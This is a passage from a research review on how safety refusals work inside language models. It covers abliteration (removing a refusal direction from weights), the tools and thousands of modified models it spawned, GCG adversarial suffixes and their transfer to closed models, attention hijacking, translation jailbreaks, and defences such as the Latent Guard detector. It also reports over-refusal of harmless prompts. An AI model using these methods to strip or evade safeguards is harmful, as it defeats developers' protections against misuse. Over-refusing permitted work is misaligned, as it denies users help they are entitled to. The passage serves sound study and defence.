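The April post already discusses whether it was right to publish a new way to jailbreak a model's weights. The team did not think publication created new risk. They argued that fine-tuning could already remove safety training cheaply, and that the developers of every model in the study had also released its base model, which had never had safety training.

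By June their position had shifted slightly. In the paper's ethics statement, they estimate that removing refusals from a 70-billion-weight model costs less than $5 in computing. They describe the method as simpler than fine-tuning because it requires no training run and no examples of harmful answers. They acknowledge that it "marginally lowers the bar" for jailbreaking open-weight models, but conclude that it does not substantially change the risk of releasing them.

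They were right about the cost. Lermen and colleagues had already used fine-tuning to remove the refusals from a model of that size for less than $200, a price that would hardly have stopped a determined attacker.

But fine-tuning had obstacles besides price. It requires a set of harmful answers and someone able to run the training, and the teams that attacked Llama 2 had mostly kept their data to themselves. Ablation needs only harmful questions, and public test sets have plenty of those. Arditi and colleagues also released their code, and a demonstration notebook came with the post. Their ethics statement doesn't discuss the code separately from the method. The method is so short that if they had withheld the code, someone else would probably have written it within weeks.

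The argument from base models is weaker than it looks. A base model does not reliably answer questions, whereas an edited chat model is a competent assistant that does not refuse. If the two were equally useful to an attacker, there would have been little demand for a way to edit chat models, but one of the supervisors later admitted underestimating that demand.

The team argued that publishing evidence of how fragile safety training is would inform decisions about releasing more powerful models, and might push researchers towards sturdier methods. They also accepted that the risk of misuse, though low at the time, could become significant as models improved. These claims depended on what readers would do with the finding, which nobody could check in June 2024.

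### One direction or several

The paper's title suggests a stronger claim than its experiments support. The experiments show that removing one direction is enough to stop most refusals, but they don't rule out that removing a different direction would do the same.

Wollschläger and colleagues looked for such alternatives in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They searched for whole regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. Their regions are cones, made up of all the vectors of the form

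r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ at least 0 and not all of them 0

The vectors b₁ to bₙ are at right angles to one another, and n is the dimension of the cone. When n = 1, the cone is the single direction from the 2024 paper. When n = 2, it is a quarter of a plane and contains infinitely many directions. Every model tested had cones of up to five dimensions. As the dimension increased, more of the directions inside the cone worked poorly, and this decline set in faster in small models than in big ones.

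These directions could still all act on the same mechanism, even if they are at right angles, because later layers of the network mix everything together. When the researchers removed one direction, a second one at right angles to it also became weaker in later layers. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if removing either one left the other's strength unchanged at every layer. They trained directions to meet this standard and found several that still controlled refusal. Each was less effective than the original on its own, but in Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together worked better than removing the original. However, the mechanisms may be less distinct than they appear, because the researchers trained all of these directions towards the same target answers.

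Besides harmful requests, models also decline questions that are too vague to answer, tasks they cannot do, and questions that assume they have a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. Most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, so the directions overlap but are clearly different.

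Yet adding any of them had much the same effect. With any of the 11 directions added, Gemma 2 9B refused 92% to 100% of harmful requests and 93% to 100% of harmless ones. At that strength the model refuses almost everything, so the directions have little room to differ, but the paper reports the same trade-off at lower strengths. The directions did change how the model refused. The one for questions that treat the model as human made it remind the user that it isn't, and the one for vague requests made it briefly express confusion.

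Removing directions had less uniform effects. A direction computed from one kind of refusal mostly did a poor job of removing the others, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds got the models to answer between 69.5% and 87.1% of the harmful requests they had refused. Joad and colleagues conclude that the different kinds of refusal share a common core, with specialised features around it. Their evidence for that core is better than their evidence about what any one direction removes, because some of the removal results are hard to reconcile. They report that removing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse, but on their pooled test set, removing it got Gemma 2 9B to answer only 1.8% of the requests it had refused.

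The most recent work partly settles the question. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (October 2026), Wang, Miehling and colleagues asked how many dimensions are needed before adding more gives no further control. For refusals that come from safety training, one dimension was enough, although several different directions each worked. For refusals unrelated to harm, such as when a model is told to turn down every request and then asked to compare nuclear fission with fusion, even five dimensions were not enough. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) similarly finds that mistaken refusals of harmless requests spread over more dimensions than refusals of harmful ones.

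On this evidence, the 2024 finding holds for the refusals it was about, if "a single direction" means that one direction is enough, not that only one exists. It doesn't extend to refusal in general. Wang and colleagues tested only two models, with 3 and 8 billion weights, so the original paper's caution about larger models still applies. Their result also doesn't explain Llama 2's behaviour, because removing one direction worked in both of their models even when the prompt contained an explicit instruction to refuse harmful requests.

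The distinction matters to defenders but not to attackers, who need only one direction that works. A developer who monitors a single refusal direction for tampering, or trains a model to protect it, may still leave the model open to attacks on other directions that control refusal.

### Why refusal is so easy to isolate

A model's grasp of right and wrong is much harder to remove than its refusals. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, traced both through the training of OLMo-3-7B, a model whose developer publishes intermediate versions. The representation of moral content formed during pretraining and barely changed in post-training. The refusal direction hardly existed before post-training, and its cosine similarity with the closest equivalent in the base model was only 0.155. Removing the refusal direction cut refusals on the test requests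 from 25% to zero and left the model's moral judgements nearly unchanged.

In that model, the decision to refuse depended on a narrow signal that the request is harmful, rather than on the broader moral knowledge the model uses when asked to judge a situation. The results were less clear in other models. Llama 3.1 8B seemed to draw on broader moral content. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and that reasoning could change whether it refused.

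Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, offers a more mundane reason for the concentration, which is that the refusals in training data tend to start with the same words. If thousands of examples all teach a model to begin with "I'm sorry", each one pushes its activations the same way, whatever the request was about. Labunets measures the variety of openings with a quantity called stable rank, which in this case reduces to

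stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common first token)

The stable rank is 1 if every refusal begins with the same token (a word or word fragment) and 10 if the refusals are split evenly among ten first tokens. In experiments on a one-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, training on refusals with more varied openings tended to spread refusal over more dimensions, and removing a single direction then stopped fewer refusals.

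This would be an easy improvement for developers to make if it holds up in models of a useful size, which nobody has yet shown. It also addresses only ablation, so an attacker can still fine-tune the model.

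## What followed the publication of the refusal direction

In April 2024, Arditi and colleagues predicted that publishing the refusal direction would create no new risk, because fine-tuning could already remove a model's refusals. One of the project's supervisors later added, in a review of their April post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, that one person who cares enough to fine-tune a model can share it with everyone else. If these arguments were right, the new method should have attracted little interest.

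### From a forum post to automatic software

During 2024, after the refusal direction was published, other people wrote a software library for removing it and a tutorial on Hugging Face's blog, and the practice became popular under the name abliteration. At first, users had to choose by hand where in the network to find the direction and how strongly to remove it, and the results depended on those choices. In 2025, a developer named Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released a program that searches for good settings automatically. Richard Young, a researcher at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, traces this history in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026).

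In Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says that removing a model's guardrails used to take a senior employee at a leading AI lab, and that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it. His company sells protection against misuse, and he overstates how hard it used to be, since hobbyists were already removing refusals from Llama 2 in 2023. A $400 laptop could handle only a small model.

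Abliteration now takes very little time or skill. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) tested four abliteration tools on sixteen models with roughly 7 to 15 billion weights. Weidmann's program worked on all sixteen, including one with a design that the other tools could not handle. On the eight models for which Young reports times, it took 33 to 109 minutes per model on a data-centre chip. Another tool took about two minutes per model.

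### Thousands of modified models

Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and more than 6,000 by the end of May 2026, according to Michigan Public. Under the April post, a comment gives a count of more than 2,000, and the supervisor's later review gives about 5,000, including three with over 100,000 downloads each. Both counts probably date from between 2024 and the end of May 2026. The site now has more abliterated models than models whose guardrails were removed in other ways, according to NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security.

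These figures are rough because the review counted models with "abliterated" in their names, which can include several versions of the same model and miss models with other labels. For example, Young has published 41 models with their refusals removed, and their naming pattern doesn't include the word. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a broader study, looked at open-weight models whose safety behaviour people had altered by any method. It drew on 8,608 repositories, a figure that isn't comparable with the counts of abliterated models.

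An attacker needs only one good copy, so the total number of copies matters less than whether somebody has modified the model the attacker wants. Such a copy usually exists. For his 2026 study, Young worked with ten open-weight models and found that other people had already published versions of nine of them with refusals removed. One of the nine, Qwen3.8-27B, had appeared on Hugging Face only that August, about three months before he checked.

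Young justifies releasing his own modified models by arguing that comparable ones were already available and that other researchers need the exact models to check his results and test defences. The first argument doesn't apply to the tenth model, OLMo 2 32B, because he had found no public version without refusals. He still released five modified versions of it, behind a login page that automatically approves every request. He acknowledges that this records who downloads the models but doesn't limit who can have them. He withheld five versions of Gemma 2 27B because Google's terms for that model prohibit attempts to get around its safety filters. The licences of the other models permitted redistribution, in one case only for research.

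### What abliteration does to a model's abilities

Abliterated models usually keep most of their abilities, but some are badly degraded. Young's 2025 comparison measured the change in three models, using three of the four tools. The largest losses were on GSM8K, a school mathematics test.

| Model | Original GSM8K score | After Weidmann's program | After the two other tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.6% | 40.1% | 43.6% and 44.4% |
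| Mistral 7B | 48.5% | 48.4% | 47.6% and 48.3% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 70.9% | 52.1% | 72.4% and 70.5% |

Yi's mathematics score fell by 18.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of its original value, while its scores on general knowledge and common sense fell by less than two points each. Young suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may share some mechanisms. If so, the overlap must be limited, because the other two tools barely changed Yi's mathematics score. A poorly chosen edit would explain the drop just as well, and Young ran each tool only once per model.

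The edits also varied in how well they removed refusals. After editing with Weidmann's program, Zephyr 7B refused 2 of 100 harmful requests and StableLM 2 12B refused 54. Zephyr was an easy case because its developers had trained it without particular attention to safety. Across eight models, those that still refused most often also tended to show the largest changes in behaviour on harmless prompts, so heavier edits were not reliably more effective. Young counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which probably overstated how many remained. When he checked 900 answers with a separate classifier, it classified 95.7% as non-refusals, compared with 72.2% for the phrase search. Many of the disputed answers gave a warning and then answered the question.

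Abliteration can change behaviour that has nothing to do with refusal. A July 2026 experiment that Young cites compared a Gemma 4 model and a Qwen 3 model with abliterated versions of each. Every week for 18 weeks, the models predicted whether each of 60 shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall, making 21,600 decisions in total. None of the models refused, so any difference between an original and its abliterated version was a side effect. The abliterated Gemma was more optimistic than the original by 12.2 percentage points, and the abliterated Qwen by 7.4. Both abliterated models justified their predictions at greater length and used fewer words expressing uncertainty when asked to criticise themselves. Confidence fell in the Gemma model but rose in the Qwen model.

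The same person made both abliterated models, so another person's edits might have different side effects. Still, the result is a warning to researchers who use abliterated models to study what the originals would do if they didn't refuse, because the edited models may also differ in ways the researchers haven't measured.

### Compliance without competence

A model that no longer refuses a task may still be bad at it. Young reports a result from David and Gervais (2026), who removed a single direction from a model and then tested it on security work. Its rate of compliance with unsafe requests rose from 0.10 to 0.47, but its score on the security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. Young also cites Carleo and colleagues (2026), who asked abliterated coding models to insert vulnerabilities into software. The models agreed, but their success rate depended on their size.

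The number of requests a model stops refusing overstates how much more it can help an attacker. In Young's 2026 tests of larger models, a second automatic judge rated only about three-quarters of the non-refusals as harmful. Even a harmful answer may be wrong or too vague to use, and neither judge measured that.

This is reassuring about weak models but less so about stronger ones, because the limit is the model's ability, which developers keep improving.

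### Do newer models resist abliteration?

Weidmann has claimed that the original technique works well on older models but is "woefully inadequate" on the latest ones. In 2026 he added a second method to his program, which adjusts parts of the network so that they respond to harmful requests more as they do to harmless ones. This method doesn't rely on finding a refusal direction. If he is right about the newer models, developers have somehow made refusal harder to isolate, which would be good news for defenders even if the new method gets around it.

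Young tested the claim in November 2026 on five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same family. He removed refusals with three or four direction-based methods and with Weidmann's new one, then gave every model 972 harmful prompts. An automatic judge decided which answers were refusals. The table shows how much more often the newer model refused than the older one, in percentage points. A positive number in the last two columns means more refusal survived in the newer model.

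| Older and newer model | Before any edit | After direction-based methods (average) | After Weidmann's new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B, Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

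Only the OLMo pair clearly fits Weidmann's account. Before modification, the two models refused about equally often, but direction-based removal left far more refusal in the newer one. After one of these methods, the older model refused 3.6% of the prompts and the newer one 65.0%. Weidmann's new method reduced the newer model's refusal rate to 10.8%. A possible explanation is that refusals with more varied opening words are harder to remove with a single direction, as Labunets found, though Young did not check whether this was true of Olmo 3.1.

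The Gemma result depends on the prompts. On 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled himself, direction-based removal left 49.3 points more refusal in the newer model than in the older one. On the other 772 prompts, which came from public test sets, it left 6.8 points less. In the larger Qwen pair, Weidmann's new method did worse on the newer model, the opposite of what he would predict. The newer Mistral model started out refusing far more often than the older one, but either kind of method eliminated that advantage.

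Several of these differences could be due to chance. The methods search partly at random, and Young ran each search only once for the four larger pairs. When he repeated the searches on the small Qwen pair, the share of prompts a model refused typically changed by about 9 points and in one case by 25, and the 14.2-point increase under Weidmann's new method disappeared. Only the OLMo increase exceeded the noise under both of the ways Young estimated it. The organisation that developed the OLMo models also made the automatic judge, but the increase was nearly the same with a second judge from another developer.

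Even the OLMo result doesn't mean the newer model is safe from abliteration. Young limited how long each search could run and how far it could change the model, and people outside the study had removed more of the refusals. A public abliterated version of Olmo 3.1 refused only 0.7% of the prompts, and one of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4%, compared with 14.0% for Young's best attempt. Both public versions had average benchmark scores within one point of the original models' scores. A developer who tested Olmo 3.1 with only the older methods could easily have concluded that its safeguards were hard to remove.

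### Who uses the models, and for what

The evidence that people want these models for harmful purposes is thin. According to the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit cited by Michigan Public, a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. On a cybercrime forum, Alice's researchers saw one user ask how to get around a model's guardrails to make scam calls, and another recommend Weidmann's program. Several users on X said they had used abliterated models to make pornography, which may or may not have been illegal.

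None of these reports shows that an abliterated model gave anyone help they couldn't have got elsewhere, or that a crime followed. The chat-room claim doesn't establish which kind of model the person used. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, concludes that malicious use is increasing, but it covers uncensored models made by any method. It also describes finding such models in the wild as the biggest obstacle to studying them.

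Better evidence will be hard to get, because nobody can monitor a model running on someone else's computer, and download counts measure interest at best. The lack of confirmed cases of harm is therefore weak evidence that there are none, but the thousands of uploads do not amount to thousands of cases.

Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, worries less about the information abliterated models give users than about the encouragement. He describes the models cheerfully praising a user's idea of building a bomb, and fears the effect on somebody who has no one else to talk to. His consortium demonstrated abliterated models to members of the US House of Representatives in April 2026. One of the members, Andy Ogles, said afterwards that people could use such software to build weapons of mass destruction. The demonstration could show that the models were easy to get and would answer questions, but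 it would take a very different test to establish that they could help someone build such a weapon.

Many people have legitimate reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Schwartz mentions cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and Hunter says police may use modified models to simulate terrorist attacks. Young adds psychology, audits for bias, and fiction that involves violence. One of the four tools in his 2025 comparison began as a way to remove censorship from Chinese models. Abliteration may not remove it completely, since another study Young cites found that it removed refusals but left a bias about Taiwan.

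Abliteration reduces over-refusal, the more everyday complaint that models turn down harmless requests. Young gave his edited models 350 harmless prompts, many of which only sounded dangerous. In his main comparison, 41 of the 42 models refused significantly fewer of them than their original versions did.

Weidmann defends his program on broader grounds, telling NPR that a handful of companies currently decide what AI models may say, and that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench their power. He is also working to keep the program available if hosting sites start removing abliterated models. His argument is strongest against political censorship and over-refusal. It does little to address the concern that someone could get help with a bomb, because the edit removes useful refusals along with useless ones.

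### The forecast in hindsight

In the review under *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the supervisor says the technique became unexpectedly popular because it is easier and cheaper than fine-tuning, and because other people wrote libraries and tutorials for it. But the supervisor maintains that the technique hasn't made much difference to the availability of open models without refusals, which would have been available anyway.

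The supervisor is probably right about availability, given how cheap fine-tuning already was. It is less clear whether modified versions of nearly every new release would have appeared so quickly without the paper. Fine-tuning could have become just as automatic, but by NCITE's count abliteration is the method people chose. There is no good estimate of how much harm the paper added, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it or see most use of the models. The claim of "no new risk" was too strong in 2024, but the evidence since then doesn't establish that the added risk was large.

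The benefits are uncertain too. According to the supervisor, the paper has more than 400 citations, inspired at least some research inside every frontier lab, and led to work on guarding models against the technique. The supervisor thinks the paper probably also made people more aware of how fragile the safeguards on open-weight models are, but doesn't know whether that changed anything.

The forecast's main weakness was that the team compared the new method only with fine-tuning. They gave less thought to what other people would build from the method, and by the end of 2025 somebody had turned it into a program for people who couldn't have used either method on their own.

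## Studies of how jailbreaks work inside a model

Abliteration requires a copy of the weights, so anyone attacking a hosted model through a chat window needs a jailbreak instead. People found many jailbreaks before anyone could explain why they worked. Researchers can look for the explanation in open-weight models by comparing activations when a jailbreak succeeds with activations when the model refuses.

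### Suffixes found by a machine

Most early jailbreaks were scenarios that people wrote by hand. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, automated the process with GCG, the search program that Arditi's team later used as a comparison for directional ablation. GCG looks for an adversarial suffix, a short string that makes a model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. The suffixes usually make no sense to a human reader. Finding one requires access to a model's weights, but anyone can then type it into any chat window.

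The team created the AdvBench test set for this paper. A single suffix got Llama 2-Chat 7B to comply with 84% of 100 harmful instructions that were not used in the search. Suffixes found on the open-weight models Vicuna and Guanaco also worked on closed models, whose weights the team did not have. The table shows the share of 388 harmful requests that each closed model complied with.

| Model | No attack | Best single short suffix | Any of four suffixes |
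|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column makes the attack look more effective than it is, because the attacker gets several tries at each request. For PaLM 2, the team also sampled eight answers per try and needed only one to comply. Any reasonable attempt at the task counted as a success, even if the answer would have been useless to a criminal.

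Zou and colleagues suspected that the GPT models were especially vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because the suffixes also worked on PaLM 2. The team shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, and then released its code.

All of these closed models are obsolete, and the success rates against them don't indicate how well the attacks would work on the models of 2026. Researchers still use the search method as a standard test of safeguards. The 2023 paper also warns that image recognition had faced similar attacks for years without a practical solution. The best defences made systems slower and less accurate and covered only narrow kinds of attack, so almost nobody used them.

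### One suffix under observation

Arditi and colleagues took a first look at how an adversarial suffix affects the refusal direction. They gave a small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat, 128 harmful requests that it normally refused. They ran each request alone, with an adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The random suffix controlled for the effect of adding any text at all.

At the last token before the reply, the activations for harmful requests with no suffix pointed strongly along the refusal direction. Adding a random suffix changed this little, but adding the adversarial suffix removed most of the refusal component and left the activations looking much like those for harmless requests.

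The team then traced the signal to the model's attention heads, which let the activation at one token draw on earlier tokens. Each layer of a transformer has many heads, and they can draw on different parts of the text. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally drew on the harmful request. When the adversarial suffix was present, they drew mostly on the suffix instead, and their contribution to refusal fell sharply.

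This is a neat account of how a nonsense suffix could switch off a refusal, but it rests on one suffix in one model with fewer than 2 billion weights. The paper acknowledges this and does not claim a full explanation. It also notes an apparent conflict with *Representation Engineering*, which reported that adversarial suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness.

### Why some suffixes work on many requests

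In a later, larger study, *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) investigated why some jailbreak suffixes work on many more instructions than others. They used GCG to find 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, optimizing each against a single request, and combined them with 741 harmful instructions to make nearly 900,000 prompts. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%.

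The team first looked for the route by which a suffix affects the reply. Chat software adds a few standard markers after the user's text to signal the model's turn. In 1,000 successful jailbreaks, the team blocked the flow of information from the suffix to these markers, and the attacks almost always failed. Blocking other routes stopped them only occasionally. Blocking the route to the markers usually defeated the attack even when the reply already began with agreement, so a suffix does more than produce that opening.

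In the reverse experiment, the researchers took 300 pairs of failed and successful attacks on the same request and copied the attention output at the markers from the successful run into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. So most of a suffix's effect comes through a handful of tokens just before the reply begins.

To measure how thoroughly a suffix takes over those tokens, the team calculated its share of what attention adds to the activation at the last one:

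share = (s · y) / (y · y)

Here y is everything that attention adds at that token in a given layer, and s is the part from the suffix. Suppose y is (3, 4) and the suffix supplies (3, 3). The suffix's share is (3 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (3 × 3 + 4 × 4), or 21/25, which is 84%. The rest of the prompt supplies (0, 1), whose share is 4/25, or 16%. The shares always add to 100%.

In the upper half of the network, GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the share that other text, including a handwritten jailbreak, had in the same position. The harmful request's share shrank to almost nothing. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking. Across 350 suffixes, the ones that hijacked more also tended to work on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in the layer where the link was strongest. The pattern held even among attempts that the model refused, so it wasn't simply a by-product of success.

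This greatly strengthens the evidence for the 2024 observation, but a correlation of 0.55 leaves much of the variation unexplained, and most of the analysis concerns a model with 2 billion weights. It also covers only one family of jailbreaks. Handwritten jailbreaks hijack attention too, though less strongly than GCG suffixes, and the team does not establish how far the mechanism explains other attacks.

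### A harmful request the model does not refuse

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found in tests on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B that the models often still represent a request as harmful when a successful suffix makes it look harmless at the last token.

The researchers compared activations at the end of the user's request and at the end of the markers that follow it. They focused on the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it had accepted and harmless ones it had refused. At the end of the request, the accepted harmful requests resembled other harmful ones, but at the end of the markers they resembled requests the model had accepted. The refused harmless requests resembled other harmless ones at the end of the request and refused ones at the end of the markers. The activations therefore seem to reflect harmfulness first and the decision to refuse a few tokens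 later. Leaving out the markers also cut Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%, which suggests that much of the decision forms there. GCG suffixes act through these same markers.

Similarity between activations doesn't show how they affect a model's behavior, so the team also computed a direction for each concept and added it to the activations. Both directions could make a model refuse harmless requests. To tell them apart, the researchers asked the model after each request whether the request could cause harm. The model now had to answer yes if it judged the request harmful and no if it judged it harmless.

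A model should answer no when asked whether a request about killing the lights in a room is harmful. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests like this one tended to change the answer to yes, while adding the refusal direction generally left it at no. The team reports this pattern for Qwen2 and Llama 3. They worded the question differently for each model because small models sometimes ignored the question and responded to the original request.

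The newer evidence may explain why a model in Arditi's experiments called yoga dangerous after researchers added the refusal direction. Adding that direction probably produced the refusal directly, and the model's claim of danger was a justification that accompanied it. The separation between refusal and harmfulness could also reconcile the 2024 result with *Representation Engineering*, since a suffix can suppress refusal while leaving the harmfulness signal largely unchanged.

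The paper then examined three kinds of jailbreak. Adversarial suffixes and handwritten role-play templates generally suppressed the refusal signal, but the harmfulness signal often stayed high. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal as well, so the model represented the request as harmless. Jailbreaks therefore involve at least two kinds of failure, and fixing one may not help with the other.

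### A detector that reads the harmfulness signal

If a jailbroken model still registers harm, its developer can read that signal and block the request whatever the model was about to answer. The researchers built such a detector, which they call Latent Guard. It computes

score = average over layers of [cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless)]

where h is the activation at the end of the request, the two μ's are average activations for known harmful and harmless requests, and cos is cosine similarity. A positive score means the request is closer to the harmful average, and the detector flags it. The averages need only about 100 examples of each kind. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the check costs almost nothing and finishes before the reply begins.

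The team compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate model with 8 billion weights that Meta trained to recognise unsafe text. The first three columns of results show how many successful jailbreaks each detector caught. The last column shows how many harmless requests each detector passed after the chat model had refused them.

| Chat model | Detector | Suffixes | Persuasion | Role-play templates | Harmless requests |
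|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Latent Guard | 100.0% | 41.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 76.0% | 84.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Latent Guard | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100.0% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama Guard 3 | 99.2% | 6.8% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | Latent Guard | 100.0% | 75.0% | 53.5% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 97.8% | 17.8% | 91.4% | 50.0% |

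Latent Guard has a large advantage on persuasion attacks, though it still missed between a quarter and three-fifths of them. It also kept working after fine-tuning. Models trained on 50 to 400 examples of compliance accepted harmful requests they hadn't seen before, but their harmfulness signal hardly changed. A company that lets customers fine-tune its hosted model could therefore keep running the check on the customers' versions. Like other filters, the check offers no protection for a downloaded model.

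The detectors performed much worse on unfamiliar material. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, the Llama 3 and Qwen2 detectors caught only about a third of the unsafe messages, and the Llama 2 detector flagged nearly two-thirds of the safe ones. On OpenAI's content moderation examples, the Llama 3 and Qwen2 detectors caught between 20% and 53%, depending on the category. Using a few examples from the same category raised this to between 83% and 96%. This is probably because each kind of harm has a somewhat different direction, so an average computed from one mixture of requests works poorly on another. A provider would therefore need examples of the harms it expects.

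Translating a harmful request can also keep a model from refusing it. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on harmful requests in 18 languages. Llama 3.1 8B complied with about 8% of translated requests in the languages with the most training text, and with more than 70% in those with less. The study counted every reply that an automatic judge didn't class as a refusal as compliance, so some of these replies may have been harmless. For most languages, a simple classifier could still tell harmful from harmless requests using the activations, but too little of that signal reached the refusal direction to trigger a refusal.

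A detector could catch many of those requests. But in some of the languages with the least training text, the classifier did little better than chance in the later layers. Safety training that only strengthened the link between harmfulness and refusal would fail there too, because the harmfulness signal is weak.

All the jailbreaks in the Latent Guard test were designed to bypass refusal, and none to fool the detector. Persuasion sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal even so, and an attack designed to lower it would probably be more effective. The results support using the detector as one layer of a hosted system's defences rather than as a replacement for filters like Llama Guard.

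### Better jailbreaks from the same measurements

A search such as GCG scores a candidate suffix only by its effect on the model's output. A search that also uses the internal changes that accompany success has more information and can improve faster. Ben-Tov and colleagues used their measure of hijacking both to guide the search for suffixes and to weaken the suffixes' effect. The first two columns of results show the share of harmful requests that an average suffix worked on. The last two show the success rate of a separate set of about 1,500 attacks.

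| Model | Ordinary search | Guided search | Attacks without the defence | Attacks with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.2% | 20.9% | 60.0% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1% | 9.5% | 60.0% | 23.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 35.1% | 38.6% | 60.0% | 16.3% |

The guided search took no more computing than the ordinary one. Gemma 2 showed the largest gain in percentage points, and Llama 3.1 the largest relative gain, with the average suffix working on more than four times as many requests as with the ordinary search. Qwen 2.5 improved only slightly. The defence reduces the influence of whatever the markers before the reply draw on most heavily. It requires no retraining and lowered the models' scores by at most 1 percentage point on the MMLU exam and about 2 on a test of everyday helpfulness. But the team found the suffixes with the defence switched off, so an attacker who knew about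 it might find others that still worked.

Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025), in *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, report attack success rates of 80% to 95% on small open models within minutes or seconds, where earlier methods often failed or took hours. They released their code and present the work as useful for both attack and defence, although the result they demonstrate is an attack.

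How much these gains matter depends on whether the jailbreaks also work on closed models. Anyone with a model's weights can already remove its refusals by fine-tuning or abliteration, so a faster way to jailbreak that model adds little. A suffix found on an open model that also worked on a closed one, as happened in 2023, would add much more. The recent results show that guided search helps against open models, but they don't show that it makes this kind of transfer easier. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured their improvement on three open models, and Winninger and colleagues concentrated on four with between 1 and 3 billion weights. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues had already described the transfer of such jailbreaks to closed models as unclear.

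### Which explanations helped defenders

The finding that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal has helped defenders more than attackers. It led to a detector that needs little compute and caught persuasion-based jailbreaks better than a dedicated filter. It also gives developers a reason to check whether a model failed to recognise harm or recognised it and failed to act on it. The paper on hijacking produced both a stronger attack and a partial defence. A provider can use that defence on a hosted model without exposing the activations to attackers, which favours the defender unless suffixes designed to evade it transfer well between models. Ben-Tov and colleagues expect further work to improve both attacks and defences. The speedups that Winninger and colleagues report mainly help attacks, including those that developers run on their own models before release.

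Explaining how jailbreaks work can also help correct safety tests. WMDP is a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and hacking. Evaluators sometimes treat scores on such benchmarks as evidence about how safely a model behaves. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B the same questions with and without the answer options. The models refused many of the open questions but almost none of the multiple-choice versions, even of questions they usually refused in open form.

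In Llama 3.1, the probability of a refusal normally rises gradually from about the 11th layer. When harmful questions were multiple-choice, the model selected a letter between the 15th and 18th layers and the refusal never formed. Its activations had a cosine similarity of only about 0.04 with the refusal direction, close to the figure for benign questions, compared with 0.11 to 0.12 when the same questions were open-ended. Disabling the ten attention heads that contributed most to selecting a letter raised the probability of a refusal only from under 1% to about 5%, but disabling other heads in the same layers had almost no effect. The evidence from Qwen3 was much weaker.

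Attackers learn little from this finding, because an earlier study that Epifantsev and colleagues cite had already shown in 14 models that multiple-choice formats get around refusals. Evaluators learn that a multiple-choice score measures what a model knows, and that they have to ask open questions to test whether it would refuse to share that knowledge.

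## Defences for open-weight models and how they were broken

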